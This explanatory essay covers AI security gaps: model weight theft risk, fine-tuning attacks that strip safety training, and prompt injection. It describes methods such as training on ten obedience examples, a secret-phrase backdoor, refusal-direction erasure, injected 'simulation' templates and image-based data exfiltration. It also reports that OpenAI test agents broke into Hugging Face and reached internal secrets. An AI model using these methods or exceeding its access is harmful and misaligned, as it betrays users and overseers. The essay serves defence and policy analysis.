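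European law gives the policies some force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California goes further in one respect by fining large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. These fines give companies a reason to keep their security commitments, but perhaps also to make weaker ones.

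### What has happened so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The security lapses that came to light in 2026 did not involve the theft of weights.

The incident closest to weight theft involved Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April, on the day Anthropic began offering the model to a limited set of users, a group of unauthorised users reached it through a contractor's access. They could send requests to the model on somebody else's servers, but Anthropic could cut them off, which it could not have done if they had taken a copy of the weights.

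The other lapses at Anthropic were mistakes. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI models under test broke into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Such secrets are usually passwords and keys, which may help an attacker get further, but reaching them is again different from copying weights.

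This evidence suggests that contractors, configuration errors and the company's own agents deserve as much attention as foreign hackers, though it doesn't show how often theft occurs.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence that weights are secure than it looks. If five companies each faced an independent 10% chance of theft every year, the chance that all five would get through three years without a theft is 0.9 to the fifteenth power, or about 21%. A clean record would be unsurprising even if the risk were this high. The public record also covers only thefts that somebody noticed and disclosed, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

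### How much could theft add?

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a developer shows that the chance of some catastrophe over three years is 0.1% if nobody steals the weights. Suppose also that the weights have a 10% chance of being stolen each year, and that the catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening if they are stolen.

The chance of at least one theft in three years is

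q = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

and the total risk is

R = (1 − q) × 0.1% + q × 5% = 0.07% + 1.36% ≈ 1.4%

The real risk is therefore about fourteen times the figure in the safety case. The safety case contains no false statements, but it omits a condition, and about 95% of the risk comes from cases where that condition fails.

The calculation also shows that making theft less likely would lower the total more than improving the filters, which a safeguards team could not see from its own figure alone. If the developer improved its filters enough to cut the 0.1% to 0.05%, the total would fall only from 1.43% to 1.39%. If it cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 1%, the total would fall to about 0.25%.

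The chance of theft is the least well supported of the three inputs, because there are no confirmed cases to estimate it from, it differs greatly between a criminal gang and an intelligence agency, and companies keep the relevant details secret. The harm after a theft is almost as uncertain because it depends on what the thief wants. A state might guard the model and use it for its own research, while a criminal might publish it within a week. The 0.1% figure is the best supported, since a red team can measure how long the safeguards delay people.

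Even if the chance of catastrophe after a theft were 0.5% rather than 5%, the total would still be about 0.2%, twice what the safety case claims. A developer that can't estimate the chance of theft could at least publish a range, or state how low the chance must be for its conclusion to hold.

One objection is that theft adds little because similar models will soon be free to download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a criminal who stole a model would gain only a few months over one who waited to download an equally capable one.

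This objection does reduce the risk that theft adds. Suppose open-weight models would create a 3% chance of the catastrophe over the three years whatever happened to this developer's weights, and theft, if it happened, would raise that chance to 5%. Theft would then add about half a percentage point to the total, compared with 1.3 points in the first calculation. But the total would be about 3.5%, which is higher than before because of the risk from open-weight models, and still far above a target of 0.1%.

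It also applies less well to the models that matter most. A thief who can choose will take the newest model, perhaps one that the company hasn't released, and a few months' lead may be worth a lot if the model can speed up AI research. Stein-Perlman's main worry is that if competitors can immediately steal such a model, its developer can't slow down for safety without risking being overtaken.

### Who could stop a state?

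Some research on stronger protection concerns hardware. Ordinary encryption protects weights while they sit in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls that computer can then copy them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the chip that even the machine's administrator can't read. Another proposal is a tamper-resistant module that would hold the weights and make them hard to extract. The experts who ranked priority areas for *AI Security Priorities* put confidential computing fourth for importance and the module eighth.

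Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether the outputs leaving its servers come from a particular set of weights, which should make it harder to smuggle out stolen data disguised as a model's answers. It has built trial versions of its main research systems under extreme security, partly to learn how much such security would slow its staff down. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had put little of its effort into physical security to match.

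Groups outside the companies are also working on SL5. *Securing AI from exfiltration* mentions an SL5 Task Force, which is building prototypes and drafting a standard that companies could adopt, and Intelligence Security Lab, which is developing highly secure computing clusters. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of such a standard and emphasises data centres where people can still work productively.

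Even if the weights are secure, a thief could steal the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the security levels to these methods, which someone can sometimes reveal in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A rival with the methods and enough computing power could train a similar model without the safeguards.

A single company probably can't reach SL5 by itself. Bengio and colleagues expect securing hardware supply chains and buildings to take years, and point out that companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. Pursuing SL5 alone would also slow a company down. Stein-Perlman wants SL5, but thinks even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it unilaterally, because less careful competitors would get ahead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort instead.

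Security teams have therefore accepted responsibility for protecting against theft by criminals. They have funding for this and can point to recent work, but it is hard to tell from outside how well they are doing.

Theft by states is hard to prevent, since nobody yet knows how to run a productive AI company at SL5. But parts of the problem also seem to be nobody's responsibility. A government could share intelligence about attackers with the companies, help pay for protection that no company can justify commercially, or require all of them to adopt it at once so that none falls behind. Companies have said that they need this kind of help, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign that the government would compel them to act. Until a government takes responsibility for preventing theft by states, a developer's safety case should include an estimate of that risk, because the developer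 has no grounds for assuming that someone else will prevent it.

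## Who answers for safety training that fine-tuning can remove?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, but a thief would have to steal a closed model first. Some developers sell fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on them without handing over the weights. The developer can then test each customer's version and refuse to run it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control what people do to them, so its last chance to act is when it decides whether to release them.

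### Why safety training is easy to undo

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, from an enormous amount of text. Safety training comes later and uses much less data. It teaches the model when to refuse, but mostly leaves in place the knowledge it would need to answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier study that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

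Later fine-tuning can remove the wrapper because it changes the same weights. It looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the answers in the new examples more likely:

minimise −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a request in the new data and aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. Examples of harmful answers directly train the model not to refuse. Harmless examples can also weaken refusal, perhaps because the model forgets some of its earlier training, or because training it to be more helpful makes it less likely to refuse.

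Researchers have also found signs of this shallowness inside models. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity, roughly one pattern among the thousands of numbers the model computes as it reads a request. Models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased the pattern, and refused even harmless ones when they added it.

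### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5, before and after fine-tuning. (This is not quite the opposite of a refusal rate, since a model can comply and still give a less harmful answer.)

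| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary requests and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

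The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Llama needed only five updates to its weights.

OpenAI screened customers' training data but flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Better screening was possible, because GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the researchers asked it to judge them. But GPT-4 did not flag any of the ten obedience examples. Adding 100 examples of safe behaviour to the harmful ones cut the share of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the share before fine-tuning.

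Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. The researchers trained one version to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and 63.3% of requests with the phrase, so a developer that didn't know the phrase might well have approved the model. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and the company may have changed its service since.

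The results for Alpaca and Dolly are less dramatic, but they matter more for deciding who is responsible, because nobody in those experiments was trying to do harm. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who fine-tunes a model to make a chatbot for high school students. The customer trusts the model's original safety training and doesn't retest it. The developer tested the model, but only before the customer changed it. Each has some reason to think the other has dealt with safety, and the students use a version that nobody has tested.

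### Newer models and paid services

Safety training has improved since 2023, but tampering can still remove it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

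This condition matters because an attack can badly damage a model while removing its refusals. When the damage was not limited, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to every request yet be of little use to a criminal.

Even with the condition, every model had at least one version that scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures whether answers comply and are specific and convincing. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Tampering doesn't explain all of this, since one Mistral model scored 0.64 before any tampering. The main experiments only used models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight models. In a preliminary test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

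Paid fine-tuning services are safer in principle, because the developer can inspect the training data, add safety examples, test the result and ban the customer. But researchers have bypassed these safeguards. Hossain and colleagues cite attacks that disguise harmful training data so that a service's filters accept it. They also cite a 2025 paper by Xander Davies and others on the "fundamental limitations" of defences that examine one data point at a time. Such defences can miss a harmful pattern that is visible only across the whole dataset.

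### Can safeguards be made to last?

Dozens of research teams have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. The paper called TAR the first method to prove robust under its tests, which included attacks of up to 5,000 steps (updates to the weights). RepNoise's developers reported that a model protected by their method still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

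Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For RepNoise, they used the same model, code, data and settings, but randomly shuffled the training examples, which the original code had kept in a fixed order. They ran the attack five times, and the shuffling alone was enough to make the defence fail. TAR failed in a similar test. Other small changes, such as running the same attack with different software, also weakened the defences.

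An attacker can shuffle a dataset, and can try again if the first attempt fails. Qi and colleagues want developers of tamper-resistant models to be as specific about the attacks their safeguards can withstand as safe ratings are. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. The researchers also acknowledge that the two methods may make an attack harder in some cases.

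TamperBench reached similar conclusions about more methods. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score of one Llama model by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. After the researchers tuned its settings, a method called Booster cut the harmfulness of an attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but this attack was deliberately weak, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Against the full-strength attack, no version of the two defences they tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82. Such methods might protect a company whose training data accidentally contains a few bad examples, but they won't stop a determined attacker.

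O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They listed terms related to biological threats and removed any pretraining document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the total. In a variant, they used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the model's general ability did not noticeably decline.

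The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology papers related to such threats. The filtered models resisted, and the researchers estimate that they did so more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly disabled a leading method that is applied to the finished model.

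This is the best result so far, but it has limits:

- The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. The researchers expect good training data to be a greater obstacle than computing, since the benchmark and dataset they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. Adding a second defence helped with this, but no combination survived fine-tuning and supplied information together.
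- The models were fairly weak, and the tests used questions about relatively harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.
- Filtering suits precise technical knowledge. It seems to do little against general tendencies such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

OpenAI had less success when it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model gpt-oss. It also roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, possibly because half of a large collection is still plenty to learn from. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, and point out that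 developers seldom publish enough detail for anyone to compare their methods.

### Attacking a model before releasing it

If safeguards won't last, a developer can find out how dangerous the model would be without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's staff played an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while keeping its general abilities. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, using expert data and a web browser, and separately at hacking.

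The researchers compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model crosses this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The maliciously trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the others. In further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available to the public, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

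OpenAI didn't train the rival open-weight models to cause harm, so their worst cases were probably worse than its figures show, and the comparison probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added. But the result will go out of date as fine-tuning methods improve. OpenAI also ran the attacks itself and did not publish the maliciously trained versions, so outsiders can't easily check how hard it tried to make them harmful.

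Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm from how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe the model as released, before an attacker modifies it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published shortly before gpt-oss, found no evidence in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing their models with the safeguards removed. It adds that Meta generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

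Safety researchers improve the original model's refusals and report the improvement accurately. Managers deciding on a release then treat the report as evidence of how safe the release will be, although it provides little evidence about the versions that other people will fine-tune.

### Who is responsible for the modified version?

Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who introduced a fault. Someone who uploads a modified model under a username may be impossible to identify.

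European law makes some modifiers responsible, such as businesses that substantially modify a high-risk system. However, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. A separate rule covers general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

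The purpose is to catch changes big enough to make a substantially different model, while sparing the many people who adapt models in small ways. But removing safety training is a small change by this measure. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* shows how small. The computing power for training a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it processes. The original model processed 550 billion tokens and the attack used 305 million, so the attack took

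305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

of the original computing power. The attacker could have trained for about 600 times as long before reaching one third. An attack with ten examples, like the one in 2023, would not come anywhere near it.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on ten examples would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, and an anonymous uploader who wants to spread a harmful model would ignore it anyway. A better trigger might be the modified model failing the original safety tests, since that measures the loss of safety itself. It would at least reach businesses that damage a model's safety by accident.

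Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on an unstated assumption that lawmakers can divide responsibility among clearly separate roles. They are writing about agents, but the assumption fits open-weight models just as poorly. The original developer can say that it released a model that refused harmful requests. The modifier can correctly say that the law does not count it as a provider of the model. The business that uses the model may not know that anyone changed it.

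Whether anyone owns the problem therefore depends on who does the fine-tuning. On a paid service, the developer runs the training and can test every version, so it is the natural owner. But it may leave customers to deal with accidental damage, and they may not know that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause it. A business that fine-tunes a downloaded model can run the tests itself, but under the Commission's guidelines a small modification doesn't make it responsible as a provider of the model.

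Responsibility is harder to assign when someone maliciously modifies an open-weight model. It makes no sense to rely on that person to address the problem, and the developer can't act after release. Many researchers are working on making safeguards durable, so someone is addressing that problem, though it is hard. Testing the worst case before release is much more neglected. OpenAI has shown that a developer can do this with its existing resources. Without such testing, a developer has no good answer to how dangerous its model will be once others modify it.

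### Should developers release the weights at all?

Open weights have large benefits. They let outside researchers study a model without its developer's permission, and they make control over AI less concentrated in a few companies. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research that DeepSeek's release of R1 made possible. Much of the evidence about tampering also depends on open weights, since nobody outside Meta could have tested defences for Llama so thoroughly without a copy. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls responsible openness essential for India and the Global South.

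People already use modified open-weight image models to produce sexual images of children, and according to Casper and colleagues these models have become the most common tools for this. A developer also can't undo the release of an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose larger version now has more than 3 million downloads a month from a single website. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, with limited access first, so that a developer has time to find such faults while it can still fix them.

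Supporters of release often reply that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss. The argument is sound within limits, because withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

When developers judge a new model's risk only by comparing it with models already released, the baseline shifts with every release. Suppose five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Each can truthfully say it added little, but together they have added 15 points. No single developer decided to release that much capability, and none would have assessed whether the total was acceptable. A developer can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit, as OpenAI did when it checked gpt-oss against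 its High threshold as well as against other open-weight models.

The marginal-risk argument is therefore strongest for releasing models that are clearly less capable than those already available. It does not support releasing the first open-weight model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because no comparable model would already be available to download.

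## Whose problem is prompt injection?

In a prompt injection, an attacker makes a model misbehave without retraining it. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model should treat as data, and the model follows them. Sometimes the attacker is the user, typing into a chat window. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides the instructions in a web page, document or email, and the victim is the user who asks an agent to read it.

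The model's developer, the application's builder, the company that deploys it and the user can all help prevent prompt injection. None of them can rule it out alone, and each can point to something that another could have done.

### Why models mistake data for instructions

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the application's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched. Developers label these parts and train the model to give some of them priority, but nothing enforces the labels.

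A study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggests that models rely on the style of a passage more than on its label. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, describes how the researchers attacked models with text that imitated a model's private reasoning. Rewriting the text in a different style without changing its meaning cut the attack's average success rate from 61% to 10%.

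Databases have a problem that looks similar. Suppose a clinic's website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a name. In an SQL injection (SQL is the usual language for such commands), the visitor types a piece of a command instead of a name, and the database runs it. The remedy is a parameterised query, such as

SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = ?

The program sends the visitor's text separately from this command. The text can only fill the placeholder, so the database never runs it as a command, whatever it contains.

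No equivalent exists for today's language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security staff against expecting one. Two years earlier, the NCSC had itself suggested that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk from a language model and limit the damage.

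Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) calls preventing prompt injection impossible in the general case, but a commenter replied that a different kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models, a narrower claim that is easier to defend.

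### An email assistant reads a hostile message

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions for the assistant to collect recent invoices and send them to an outside address.

The deploying company could have prevented this by letting the assistant read mail only from known senders. The application builder could have withheld the sending tool whenever the assistant was reading a stranger's message. David C recommends that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. The model developer could have trained the model to ignore instructions in emails. If the model followed them anyway, the application could still have blocked messages to unapproved addresses, or asked the user for approval before sending.

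The user is the last line of defence and probably the weakest. Willison reports a study for Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The user may also see nothing suspicious, because an attacker can tell the assistant to write an ordinary summary that doesn't mention the invoices.

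Willison described a similar case in January 2026 involving Superhuman, an email application. A hostile message caused Superhuman's assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. The application let the assistant display images from the Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Loading an image sends a request to its address, and the assistant could put stolen text in that request. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

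The failure at Cline, a coding assistant, involved several companies' products. Cline's developers used Anthropic's Claude Code to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub, and let it run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could put instructions to Claude Code in the title of a report. The sorting job had no access to the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, which should have limited the damage. But it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which did have the keys, so an attacker could plant a file there and wait for the release job to load it.

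Khan reported this privately, but Cline did not act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of the product. It only installed another program, OpenClaw, but the attacker could have done much more harm. Cline had the authority to change its own settings, so the problem was Cline's to fix, but a reviewer who looked only at the sorting job's permissions would have missed it.

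### A success rate or a guarantee?

Machine-learning researchers usually treat prompt injection as a robustness problem. They run many attacks and report the share that succeed, and a fall from 5% to 1% counts as progress. Application security engineers want to know whether any attack can succeed. If one does, they expect a patch that fixes the vulnerability.

The difference between average and worst-case loss also affects who deals with prompt injection. A model developer can publish a low success rate and leave application builders to contain the remaining attacks. A builder used to SQL injection may wait for the developer to supply a patch, or buy a filter and assume the problem is solved. David C has seen many security professionals compare prompt injection to SQL injection, and advises caution about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

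Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, criticise their own field for testing defences too gently. Researchers often test a new defence on a fixed list of old attacks, which shows little about how well it would stop an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at AI companies, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Their automated attacks try many wordings, score how close each one comes to succeeding, keep the best and vary them. The team also ran a contest for more than 500 human attackers.

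Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack described the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

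Separate programs that look for injections did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the data. The automated attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked. With that information, the attack succeeded 95% of the time by telling the model to behave well if it had only been asked for a summary, as in MELON's second run.

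These results show that someone with enough time and computing power can break the defences, but they don't measure how often ordinary criminals would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample resources, and they still recommend detectors to block unsophisticated attacks. More training data may not help. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

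### What the contests found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. More than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect injections had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. Only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, so these two rates can't be shares of all attempts and aren't comparable with the rates from the next contest.

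*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

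Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. But the contestants had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's reply.

Some attacks were also much more effective than the averages suggest. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. When the researchers repeated attacks that had succeeded once against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who finds one of these can keep using it, which puts the victim's risk above the 0.5% average.

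### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

If each hostile message has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n messages is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 300, P is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A 1% rate is realistic, since Anthropic once reported it for its browser agent against an adaptive attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. At 0.2%, 300 emails would give the attacker about a 45% chance, and roughly 1,500, which would cost almost nothing to send, would give 95%.

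Real attempts are not independent, though, and the results below show how much this matters. Anthropic released them in July 2026, from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
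| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones help little. The gap grows with the number of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99%.

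The 95% figure therefore applies better to an attacker who tries many unrelated targets than to one who keeps trying the same assistant. If the 300 targets all use the same product, the attacks will tend to succeed or fail together. That lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, but if one does, most of the others may too.

Even a test in which no attack succeeds leaves some doubt. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks each action before the agent takes it. None of 720 attacks on three recent Claude models succeeded. If the true success rate were 0.4%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no successes. That calculation assumes the attacks were independent, but they covered only 72 scenarios.

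In late August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It led Claude Code to unpack an archive and run a program, which then loaded a malicious file from the same archive. A reader pointed out to Willison that this wasn't strictly a prompt injection, because the model never obeyed an instruction from the website. The attacker's code still ran on the user's computer, and in a few cases auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to stop it.

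Progress against prompt injection is nonetheless real. Opus 5 was the most resistant model in the Gray Swan comparison, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In another public challenge, contestants sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on the older Opus 4.6 but failed to extract its secret. Willison takes this as a sign that training works, but still advises against using such an assistant where a successful attack would do irreversible damage.

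### Designs that limit the damage

Application builders can also assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit what it can achieve. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how one model writes a plan from the user's request without access to the untrusted data. A second model processes that data but can't use any tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action.

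If the user asks only for a summary, the plan has no step for sending anything, and a hostile email can't add one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks.

How much less useful the assistant becomes depends on the task. Planning before the assistant has read anything works for a request for a summary, but much less well for "do whatever Maria's email asks", because the steps are in the email. Someone also has to write the rules. And CaMeL protects actions better than content, since a hostile message might still cause the second model to leave a deadline out of the summary.

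OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, makes a similar trade-off. It limits outgoing network requests, so that an injected instruction has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that an injection could still make an answer less accurate. Its security chief said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it reduces functionality. Willison welcomed it, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

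Willison advises against giving an agent all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them makes theft much harder, but Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*). An email assistant normally has all three, which is largely why people want one.

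### Who has accepted responsibility?

Companies have sometimes declined to treat prompt injection as a flaw. In November 2025, a researcher said that Google had classed his report on Antigravity, its programming tool, as "intended behavior". He had shown that hidden instructions could make the tool leak data through images. According to Willison, who quotes him, Google's bug-bounty page for Antigravity listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as "known issues". Google said it was working on these issues but would not pay for reports of them, which gives outsiders less reason to look for more examples.

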